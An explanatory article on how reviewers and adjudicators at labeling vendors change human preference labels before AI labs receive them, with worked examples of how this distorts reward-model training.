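# How team leads, reviewers and adjudicators change human feedback labels before an AI lab receives them

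## Who handles a judgment between the rater and the AI lab?

AI labs train chatbots partly on human judgments of the chatbots' answers. A rater reads two answers to the same request and records which is better, or grades a single answer. This record is called a preference label. Labs buy many of these labels from labeling vendors, which recruit and manage the raters. Before the lab receives anything, a colleague at the vendor may check the rater's judgment, change it, send it back or throw it out.

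Vendors check raters' work to catch mistakes before the customer does, since people doing repetitive tasks hurry, misread instructions and click the wrong button. But there is no correct answer to check a preference against, and two careful people can disagree about the same pair of answers. A checker uses the same button to fix a mistake and to replace an honest opinion.

### What a preference label does once it arrives

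*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the chat models of that name, describes in unusual detail how a lab uses these labels. Raters, the people who make the first judgment on an item, wrote a request, read answers from two variants of the model, and chose the better one. They also rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches.

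Meta used the comparisons to train reward models. A reward model reads a request together with an answer and puts out one number, a score. For each comparison, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer) )

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the reward model currently scores answer A one point above answer B. If the label is "A", the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If someone at the vendor has changed the label to "B", the loss on the same pair is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction almost three times as strongly. Meta also subtracted a margin inside the brackets, which was larger when the rater had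 reported a larger difference, so changing "slightly better" to "significantly better" alters training too. The formula has no term for how many people judged the pair or whether they agreed. In the last step, Meta trained the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

A lab may need a vendor to collect more than a million comparisons or to recruit raters in several countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers collected comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A vendor recruited them, set their pay at between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education, and tried to meet the researchers' demographic targets, but did not fully succeed. A lab still has to check the work it buys. Meta observed that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, though it was referring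 to example answers written by people, not to comparisons.

### One comparison, from rater to delivery

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot for a message telling a landlord that the heating has broken. Answer A is three lines long and ready to send. Answer B is longer and mentions the tenant's legal rights. The guidelines, the written instructions for judging, call for answers that are both complete and concise but do not rank the two qualities. The rater gives the first label, marking A as "slightly better".

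A reviewer, who checks the rater's label, now opens the item with the rater's choice already on the screen. The reviewer would have picked B. The reviewer could respond in six ways, though few projects allow all of them.

| Action | What the reviewer does | What becomes of the first label |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Passes the label on as it stands | It goes forward unchanged |
| Edit | Changes part of the record, such as the strength of the preference or the written reason | The choice of A survives with altered detail |
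| Overwrite | Replaces the rater's choice with the reviewer's own | B takes its place |
| Return for rework | Sends the item back, usually with a comment | The rater submits again and the reviewer checks again |
| Reject | Refuses the label | The item drops out, or another rater starts afresh |
| Escalate | Passes the question to someone more senior | It stands until that person decides |

If the reviewer escalates, the question goes to a team lead, who supervises raters or reviewers and answers their questions about the guidelines. The lead can settle this one item, or can rule that completeness matters more than concision in general, which then applies to every similar item that follows. *How to Review Tasks in Label Studio*, a guide for new reviewers from the company behind that labeling tool, HumanSignal, gives an example of a question that needs such a ruling. A request for "a handful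 of ideas" doesn't specify how many, and reviewers may grade similar tasks inconsistently until the lead decides. On some projects, the question goes straight to the lab. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels, as saying that they answered raters' questions about edge cases "in a shared chat room".

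If the rater and the reviewer still disagree, an adjudicator decides the final label, which is then delivered to the lab. In the arrangement HumanSignal describes, the adjudicator can be a second reviewer. With only one layer of review, there is no adjudicator, and the task goes to production as soon as the reviewer finishes. HumanSignal warns that a reviewer's mistake can therefore have wider consequences than a rater's.

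Job titles vary. The project behind *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), a collection of written instructions and answers, had a "super-annotator" as its reviewer. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), on marking personal data in text, describes a quality-assurance team with "quality managers" above it. Researchers who did fieldwork at annotation companies found similar tiers.

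Label Studio's paid edition gives reviewers three buttons rather than one for each of the six actions: Accept, Fix & Accept, and Reject, according to HumanSignal's *Review annotations in Label Studio*. Accept approves the label. Fix & Accept covers everything from adjusting the edge of a box on an image to "selecting a different option", so reviewers use the same button to correct a detail and to change A to B. Reject has up to three possible outcomes, depending on how the project manager has configured it: the label leaves the queue with no rework, it returns to the original rater, or the task passes to another rater, after which the original rater can no longer change the rejected label. No button escalates a label, so the reviewer has to write to the lead to do that.

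According to HumanSignal's support page *Troubleshooting review workflows and reviewer assignments*, when a reviewer fixes a label, the software compares the rater's version with the corrected one and uses the result in the rater's performance score. The software therefore measures the disagreement, but it treats it as a fact about the rater, when it could just as well be a fact about the item.

### Every label or a sample, one label or several

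Under full review, a reviewer opens every label. The PLLuM project worked this way, and so does the standard pipeline in Scale AI's undated documentation for its Rapid product, where one person attempts the task and a second fixes or approves the result. Under sampled review, the reviewer opens only some of the labels, and the rest go through unchanged. HumanSignal notes that its sampling setting can send tasks straight to "Done" without a reviewer seeing them. This can also happen by accident, when a manager restricts review to assigned tasks and then assigns no reviewers.

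Sampled review can replace more of a rater's judgments than full review does, depending on what happens after a bad sample. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a research benchmark for generated video, inspectors check 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of the checked labels contain errors, a different rater relabels the whole batch. In a batch of 500, inspectors would check 100 labels. If they found ten errors, the batch would pass, probably with about forty more errors in the 400 unchecked labels. If they found eleven, another rater would redo all 500, including about 445 that were probably correct. This rule is sensible for video labels with a checkable answer. But for preferences, where an "error" might only mean that the inspector would have chosen differently, it could remove all of one rater's judgments from a batch. Full review with overwriting would replace only the labels on which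 the inspector and the rater disagreed.

Customers can also review the labels. Kognic, a labeling company that works mainly with driving data, says in its documentation, *Two-tier sampled review*, that clients can check a sample of any size, up to 100% of the work, after Kognic's internal review. Clients never make corrections themselves. If an internal reviewer had already handled the item, the correction normally goes to that reviewer, so the rater may never learn that the client objected.

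In adjudication, several people judge the same item separately, and then a person or a rule reconciles their judgments. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), two native speakers judged whether texts were inappropriate in their values, and a third stepped in wherever their records differed. Encord's labeling software offers two versions of adjudication. In one, reviewers pick the best labels from any of the raters and edit them. In the other, reviewers decide whether enough raters agree for the task to move on. Scale's Rapid documentation describes a consensus pipeline, in which software merges three people's responses into one, and a beta pipeline that returns all three unchanged.

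Researchers reconcile labels in many other ways. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers on language technology report their human labeling, has categories for majority vote, weighted vote, an expert's ruling, a third rater as tie-breaker, and discussion until the raters agree. It also has one for papers that keep every label as a distribution. A discussion and a majority vote can produce the same final label from the same 2–1 split, but the discussion may change the raters' opinions, while the vote leaves both opinions on record if someone keeps the individual labels.

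### Where a disagreement can disappear

The lab can see a disagreement only if it receives at least two judgments of the same item. Overwriting a label leaves only one, unless the vendor stores the first label and includes it in the exported file. Editing can also hide a smaller disagreement, by changing a hesitant "slightly better" to a confident "significantly better".

Returning a label for rework hides the disagreement between rater and reviewer more than overwriting the label does. HumanSignal explains that on projects that send rejected work back to the rater, the loop ends only when the reviewer accepts the label. In the landlord case, the rater who preferred A would eventually submit B, and the record would show a rater who chose B and a reviewer who agreed. This can happen even when reviewers cannot edit labels. Scale AI describes a "generative" pipeline in which the reviewer can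 only accept or reject work, and rejected work automatically returns to the attempt stage, so the reviewer still decides which label is final.

Rejection without rework removes the item itself, and the items most likely to be removed are contested ones, where careful, independent raters give different first labels. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, when two speakers' judgments could not be reconciled, the team discarded the text and found a replacement. Filtering can also start before review. The protocol in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which does concern preference data for reward models, prioritizes objective, low-controversy pairs and discards a pair if the person judging it cannot tell which answer is better. A lab may have good reasons to want such clean data, but the resulting dataset makes people look more unanimous than they were about the original pool.

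Approval is harder to classify. If a reviewer would have chosen B but finds A defensible and presses Accept, the approval looks like a second vote for A. HumanSignal tells reviewers to evaluate each task as if they were labeling it from scratch, and also not to penalize a rater who reached a correct result by another route. Both instructions are reasonable, but an approval doesn't show which one the reviewer was following. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) deals with a related problem, where the first label comes from an AI model. Its reviewers have to select a label themselves instead of approving or rejecting the model's, to make them less likely to accept the model's label without scrutiny. This makes their choice a better second opinion, but it still isn't independent because they see the model's label first.

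Some steps can only reveal disagreement, not hide it. A further independent label, delivered alongside the first, adds to the record without removing anything. Label Studio allows the review queue to be sorted so that the items with the lowest agreement come first. Sorting shows people which items are contested, though a reviewer may hide the disagreement when settling them. Escalation also exposes a doubt until someone rules on it, and an audit can reveal disagreement by grading the rater's work without changing the label.

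*Cultivating Pluralism* describes such an audit of real preference labels. The researchers told raters to judge by their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value. Raters had to give written reasons for every choice in training and for 28% of choices afterwards. Auditors, some of them the vendor's managers, rated samples of these reasons as high, medium or low in quality. A group of raters could move from training to the main collection only if at least 85% of its reasons were rated medium or high. The project removed more than 350 people for failing several checks, including attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the request. As described, the checks test for care and honesty, so a rater who gave a decent explanation could pass even if every auditor disliked the answer they preferred.

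### What labs and vendors have disclosed

Accounts from inside commercial projects are scarcer. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by the writer circe, describes the work of a friend, R, on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI launched in 2023. Nieman Lab lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Scale's customers. While studying mathematics and philosophy, R wrote mathematics problems with a single final answer and corrected a model's reasoning line by line. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every prompt and its answer. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but about half the tasks R received were reviews of other people's prompts, which paid $25 an hour.

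This is a second-hand account of one person's work, and it concerns mathematics data, not preference labels. The difference matters because a reviewer can work out whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Outlier also has preference work. A worker in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes comparing two models' answers to one prompt. Neither account shows whether reviewers there approve comparisons as the mathematicians approved prompts. The pay may still encourage approval, because someone on half the rate has a reason to decide quickly and approving is usually quicker than writing out an objection, though circe does not claim that reviewers behaved this way.

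The quality-assurance appendix of *Llama 2* gives a historical example from a lab. A team that Meta calls "highly skilled content managers" read the annotations by hand and approved those that Meta would use. An annotation had to fit the earlier dialogue, follow the prompt's instructions, contain no grammar or spelling errors, and avoid a list of harmful categories, such as help with crime. Reviewers could fix small faults, including those of structure and style, and then approve the annotation. If the answer needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback. The reviewers therefore took three of the six actions (approval, editing and rejection), and their feedback suggests rework as well.

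These criteria suit answers that people wrote, since a choice between A and B has no spelling to correct. The appendix opens by mentioning both written answers and comparisons, but Meta does not state that comparisons went through this process. The appendix is therefore not evidence that reviewers overwrote preferences.

Meta did screen for agreement earlier, when it selected its raters. One entrance test had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers. Members of Meta's team answered them first, and candidates passed if they matched the team on at least 27 (87%). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that OpenAI had done something similar for InstructGPT, with a "soft" cut-off at 75% agreement with its own researchers. A test like this can narrow the range of opinion among raters before they label anything, and comparing their first labels with the delivered ones would not reveal that.

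By 2026, the reviewer can be an AI agent. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes agents that check each annotation against a project's quality rules, while human experts set the standards and handle edge cases. Scale requires the agents to match expert human reviewers before it deploys them. Automated review makes it affordable to check every task, which weakens the economic case for checking only a sample. By Scale's own account, the labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass.

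Scale AI's *building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes adding a round of review by language models to the checking of mathematics-style reasoning data, just before the final check by reviewers with PhD-level knowledge. The share of items that the human reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1%. The setup, in which models debate each other about an answer, also flagged correct answers more often, by 29 percentage points on average, but Scale considered this acceptable because it caught more errors. False alarms would be harder to count on preference labels, because someone would first have to decide whose preference was correct.

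Neither of Scale's accounts gives the number of tiers a preference label passes through or the share of labels that reviewers change. The product documentation from Scale, HumanSignal, Encord and Kognic is more specific, but it lists the options a customer can turn on, not what any vendor did for any lab. The 97% figure measures how often customers were satisfied with the delivered labels, and it could be the same whether reviewers had changed one in a hundred of the first labels or one in three.

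## How often do raters disagree before review, and how much of that is error?

To measure how much disagreement a review layer could remove, researchers need to collect several independent judgments of the same pair of answers and keep them all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained individual judgments for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had published only combined labels. The work dates from 2024, so the raters compared answers from older chatbots.

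In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Each rater either called a tie or picked one answer as slightly or significantly better. On 39% of the pairs, raters preferred different answers and at least one of them rated their choice significantly better.

HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs of answers, each rated by three to five people recruited through Scale AI. The raters scored each answer's helpfulness separately, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. By this rule, raters diverged on 24% of the pairs. That figure includes the high-disagreement pairs that HelpSteer2's public release leaves out.

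Both figures are shares of pairs, not of individual judgments. One dissenter among four raters is enough for a pair to count, so a 3–1 split counts as much as a 2–2 split, and adding raters would raise the figure. Pairs on which nobody felt strongly don't count, even if two raters slightly preferred A and two slightly preferred B. A stricter count includes only pairs where some raters significantly preferred A and others significantly preferred B. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Weighted so that larger gaps between raters count more, it was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

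A fairly modest error rate could produce a figure like MultiPref's on its own, so these rates don't show that the raters wanted different things. For example, if all four raters of every pair preferred A but each recorded B by accident 12% of the time, the chance of a split would be 1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴, or about 40%.

### What the disputed pairs had in common

To look for causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely reasons into ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately on the reasons (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

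Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Formatting was a cause in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and requests that could reasonably mean two things were a cause in 20% and 22%, respectively. Some causes appeared in only one dataset. For instance, 20% of the disputed MultiPref pairs involved two different ways of refusing a request, but none of the HelpSteer2 pairs did. The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several causes.

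Errors in the answers, such as invented facts, appeared in 14% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of disagreements.

The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, which can't reveal whether a rater clicked the wrong button. Their error category covers faults in the chatbot's answer that raters missed or weighed differently, and they have no category for misclicks. The taxonomy shows that most disputed pairs gave careful people a reasonable ground for disagreeing, but not how many of the raters were careful.

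### Four sources of the same disagreement

A reviewer can usefully separate disagreements that a correction would fix from those it would only hide. The table lists four sources of disagreement. The slip is an invented example, the landlord case is from the previous section, and the other two examples come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Source | Example comparison | What happens if the same rater judges it again |
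|---|---|---|
| A slip | One answer breaks off in the middle of a sentence. The rater prefers the complete one but clicks the other. | The rater probably chooses the complete answer. |
| A factual mistake | A user asks how to find a generator of a mathematical group. One answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. The rater doesn't know this and prefers that answer. | The rater probably makes the same choice, unless someone has explained the mathematics. |
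| An ambiguous guideline | The landlord case, where the guidelines don't say whether concision or completeness matters more. | A rater who has settled on one reading repeats the choice. A rater who hasn't may switch. |
| A difference in values or taste | A user asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Both answers are nonsense verse, and raters like different ones. | A rater with a strong preference usually repeats it. A rater with a weak one may not. |

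In all four cases, the lab could receive the same record, with three raters choosing A and one choosing B. The label records the choice and perhaps its strength, but not how the rater arrived at it. To find out why the rater chose B, a reviewer who would have chosen A has to read the answers closely, check the facts or ask the rater to explain. Even a written explanation might not be enough, because a rater who prefers the shorter message could be following one reading of the guidelines or just like short messages.

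The sources of disagreement also overlap. If the lab added a rule to prefer shorter answers, many disputes about length would become guideline violations that a reviewer could correct, even though the raters' tastes had not changed. Whether a label is wrong therefore depends partly on whether the lab wants raters' own preferences or labels that consistently follow its rules.

### Could it mostly be carelessness?

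Raters may be tired, bored or in a hurry, and most of their disagreement might vanish if they paid attention. The 12% illustration shows that this is plausible. Researchers can test it by planting items with an obvious answer or by asking raters to judge the same item twice.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) checked whether its eight raters were attentive and consistent, though they judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. When the two answers were identical, the raters gave them the top score in 46 of 48 cases. When they rated other pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. The raters still agreed less about similarity of meaning than about similarity of form. Agreement also varied with the question in *PairPref* (2026). Two people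 independently judged 400 situations and agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a user's stated preference applied, but they agreed less on which replies were acceptable.

People are much less consistent when they judge which answer they prefer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of answers to their own questions. They preferred the same answer again 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A move to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so not every change was a reversal. Ten people is also a small sample.

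If the 68% were typical, some of the disagreement between raters could be the same inconsistency that appears within one rater. Suppose each person leans towards one answer and picks it with probability q each time, independently. The chance of making the same choice twice is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 68% when q is 80%. Four people who all lean towards the same answer, and each pick it 80% of the time, would fail to agree unanimously on 59% of pairs.

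Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared disagreement between raters with inconsistency within the same rater. They gave 33 graduate students 720 pairs of answers from the AI company Anthropic's preference data, with deliberately general instructions about "quality". Two students compared each pair side by side. They made the same choice (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time and chose opposite answers 19% of the time. Each student also scored the answers one at a time on another occasion. The preferences implied by those scores matched the student's own side-by-side choices only 60% of the time, though outright reversals were rarer, at 12%. Because the format changed, this is a harsher test of consistency than repeating the same task.

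Changing the format also changed which pairs the students disagreed on. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if two students' ratings of it were at least three points apart. The sets of ambiguous pairs in the two formats overlapped little (0.25, where 1 means identical sets). Some of the disagreement a vendor sees might therefore disappear if the vendor asked the question differently.

Asking a rater to judge the same item again can show whether their judgment is stable, and repeated checks will eventually expose a rater who answers at random, but they can't show whether a stable judgment is right. A rater with a false belief about mathematics will answer consistently, and so will one who always reads "helpful" as "informative" while a colleague reads it as "emotionally supportive". A changed answer is also hard to interpret, since it could come from a slip, a weak preference or a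 change of mind. A matching answer can mislead too if the rater remembers the first one.

### When the rater has no settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater can pay attention and still have no preference to report. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. Their first dataset, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100. They call this a non-attitude, meaning an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to enter something. Another person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. They call this a constructed preference, because the rater may have been thinking about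 balance one time and evasiveness the other.

These examples come from 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a genuine but unsettled opinion. They chose the cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

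Ghafouri and colleagues estimated how often people are inconsistent by looking for similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. For PRISM, they report two rates from different pools of pairs, 20% in the main text and 55% in an appendix. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100, the rate was 36%. That figure overstates inconsistency, because the researchers themselves judged that four of the seven pairs of requests differed in how harmful they were. On the other three pairs, which asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points.

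The researchers used another measure to study how inconsistency affects harm ratings. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated this ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ expected variance of a random set of the person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do in general. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings averaging 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. If both halves contributed equally to the overall mean, removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

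Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters per request and counted a rating above 50 as "harmful". The appendix lists 17 flipped requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. A close vote among five people can easily change when the pool of raters changes. The researchers don't describe a comparison with a random half of the raters, which would show how many flips were due to inconsistency. The result is therefore better evidence that small majorities are easily reversed than that inconsistent raters distort them.

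The ratio may also penalize good judgment. Someone who rates a mild privacy request at 20 and a serious one at 90 has a higher variance within the theme than someone who rates both at 90, so filtering could remove discerning raters along with erratic ones. In this dataset it would also remove the more permissive raters, so a vendor that filtered to improve quality would deliver stricter labels without anyone having chosen a stricter standard.

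Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as the explanation, because inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, which makes it hard to screen these raters out in advance. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model and how common the problem is outside the datasets they studied.

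### What reward models learn from contested items

Even when every rater's label reaches the lab, a standard reward model may not learn which items are contested. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Standard models gave the two answers in a contested pair scores about as far apart as they did when raters agreed. This happened whether the models were trained on the majority's choice or on every individual label.

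The researchers then checked whether they could use a small gap between the scores to identify pairs on which raters had strongly conflicting preferences. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random pair the raters contested as more contested than a random pair they agreed on. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by predicting a range of scores for each answer. Their model gives answer A a mean μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, and does the same for B. The difference between the two scores then follows a bell curve with

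mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for raters judging similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 stands for a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference for A, and anything above that for a significant one, with the mirror image for B. Training adjusts the curve until the area in each region matches the share of raters who gave that label.

In an invented example, two pairs each contain answers with equal mean scores. If the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will significantly prefer either answer. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer A and 23% will significantly prefer B. A model with a single score per answer would treat both pairs as ties.

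This model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 at spotting contested pairs. A related model, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These scores are modest, but the bell-curve model predicted raters' choices as accurately as the best standard model (66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2), so learning about disagreement did not make those predictions less accurate. To train either model, a lab needs pairs that still have several raters' labels.

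## How does review shrink the disagreement that is recorded?

A vendor can collect several labels for every pair of answers and still deliver hardly any of the disagreement among them. Reviewers may change some labels, or the vendor may keep only the ones that match. A small worked example, in which all the numbers are assumed, shows how large these effects can be.

### Overwriting in numbers

In the earlier example of the message to the landlord, suppose that a share p = 0.6 of raters prefer the short answer A and the rest prefer the longer answer B. If two raters judge the pair independently, both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so their first labels agree 52% of the time.

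A reviewer who reads the guidelines as favoring concision then checks the labels. This reviewer leaves every A alone and changes each B to A with probability r, where r is now a probability and not a reward score. The result is

delivered share for A = p + (1 − p)r

At r = 0.5, the reviewer changes half of the 40% of labels that favor B, which raises A's share from p = 0.60 to 0.80. A reviewer who reads the same guidelines as favoring completeness instead changes each A to B with probability r, which lowers A's share to p(1 − r), or 0.30 at r = 0.5.

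| Reviewer | r | Delivered share for A | Agreement between two delivered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | 52% |
| Favors A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 68% |
| Favors A | 0.9 | 0.96 | 92% |
| Favors B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Favors B | 0.9 | 0.06 | 89% |

The raters and their opinions are the same in every row, so 92% or 89% agreement is not evidence of clear guidelines and careful raters, though a lab that saw only those figures might think so. The two high figures reflect agreement on opposite verdicts, because the verdict now depends heavily on which reviewer checks the labels. A vendor that sends both labels to the same reviewer won't see this effect. If one label goes to the reviewer who favors A and the other to the reviewer who favors B, both at r = 0.5, the delivered labels agree only 38% of the time, which is less than with no review.

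Review doesn't always raise agreement, even with one reviewer. If 60% of the original labels are A and 40% are B, and a reviewer who favors B changes only one in six of the A labels to B, the delivered labels split evenly and agreement falls to 50%.

The model also has the reviewer decide on each label separately, so one B may be changed while another B on the same pair is kept. If the reviewer instead changed every B on half of the pairs and none on the others, the share for A would still be 0.80, but agreement would be 76% instead of 68%. And the model treats every B as a real preference, though in practice some would be slips, and changing those would make the record more accurate.

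### From shares of labels to reward scores

The standard loss for reward models comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcomes of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, defines it by giving each answer a positive "strength". The probability that a judge prefers A is A's strength divided by the combined strength of A and B. If an answer's score is the logarithm of its strength, this becomes

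P(judge prefers A) = σ(score of A − score of B)

or, turned around,

score of A − score of B = log( P ÷ (1 − P) )

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. Training adjusts the scores to make the delivered labels as probable as possible. When a pair has many labels and its score difference is unconstrained, the best fit makes P equal to the share of delivered labels that favor A. The raters' own 60–40 split has odds of 1.5 to 1, which gives a score difference of 0.41. After review at r = 0.5, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is 1.39. At r = 0.9, they are 24 to 1 and the difference is 3.18. With the reviewer who favors B at r = 0.5, the difference is −0.85, so B gets the higher score.

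*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that in this model a larger difference in quality between two answers means a more reliable preference. An almost even split among labelers is therefore evidence that the answers are about equally good. When a reviewer removes the dissenting labels, training treats the same answers as far apart in quality.

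The exaggerated difference then makes the chatbot favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) work out the last training step for a simplified chatbot that picks from a fixed list of answers. Training raises the average score but penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior. The trained chatbot's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(λ × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger λ. Suppose the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often. With λ = 1, it would give A 60% of the time if trained on the first labels, 80% after review at r = 0.5 and 96% at r = 0.9. With λ = 2, the figures are 69%, 94% and 99.8%.

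Overwriting multiplies score differences by a larger factor on contested pairs, so the lab can't cancel the effect just by strengthening the penalty. Doubling λ, for example, would cancel the effect only if review doubled every score difference. If 95% of raters prefer one answer in another pair, their labels imply a difference of 2.94. A reviewer who shares the majority's view and overwrites at r = 0.9 raises it to 5.29, or 1.8 times as much. On the 60–40 pair, the same reviewer multiplies the difference by almost eight.

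A reviewer can also widen the difference between two answers' rewards without changing which answer any rater chose. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested a loss that multiplies each label's contribution by its strength, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If six raters call A slightly better and four call B slightly better, the best-fitting difference is again 0.41. If a reviewer changes the six A labels to "much better", the difference becomes log(18 ÷ 4), or 1.50. Labs have some reason to use this loss, because a reward model trained with it scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, against 91.5 with the ordinary loss.

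All of these calculations assume that Bradley–Terry describes the raters properly. But a single score per answer can't distinguish mild preferences from firm opposing ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward functions together, so that the share of functions preferring A matches the share of people who do. That would keep firm opposition from looking like a near-tie in quality, but it would not undo a reviewer's changes, because the functions would match the 80–20 split delivered after review.

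### When each item has only one label

Some projects buy a single label per item, so the lab cannot calculate the share of labelers who prefer one option in a pair. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. That one comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the worse option. Whichever option wins, the standard loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises further above the loser's, so the best-fitting difference is infinite.

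Among pairs whose difference is already infinite, overwriting raises the share in which the difference favors A from 60% to 80% or 96%, but it can't make the difference larger.

Real reward models don't fit each pair in isolation, however. The network gives similar answers similar scores, and labs stop training before it memorizes the labels. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding with InstructGPT that a reward model's predictions on new data could get worse after one pass through the training data. Suppose 1,000 requests each have one concise answer and one complete answer, and a different rater judges each pair. If 600 raters choose the concise answer and nothing else distinguishes the pairs, the network will learn to score concise answers about 0.41 higher. If a reviewer switches 200 of the other 400 labels to the concise answer, the difference will be about 1.39. The exaggeration is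 the same as before, but it now applies to a type of answer, and nobody could find it by inspecting a single pair.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) supports the idea that single labels spread across many requests still carry information about how raters are split. Its models predict what share of raters would prefer an answer. One training set has 5,000 requests with ten labels each, and another has 50,000 requests with one label each. The single labels are enough to recover the true shares in expectation if training uses a scoring rule that gives the true probability the best average score. The labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people, and no reviewer had altered them. If reviewers had overwritten some labels, the same method would recover the share in the delivered labels, not the share among the original raters.

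### Keeping the labels that agree

Disagreement can also disappear without anyone changing a label. Suppose a vendor collects three labels for each pair, adds two more whenever the first three are not unanimous, and delivers the three that agree best. With only two possible choices, any five labels include at least three that match. The recorded agreement is therefore always 100%, although three raters would have been unanimous on only 28% of pairs like the landlord's. A wins whenever at least three of five raters prefer it, which has a probability of

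10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

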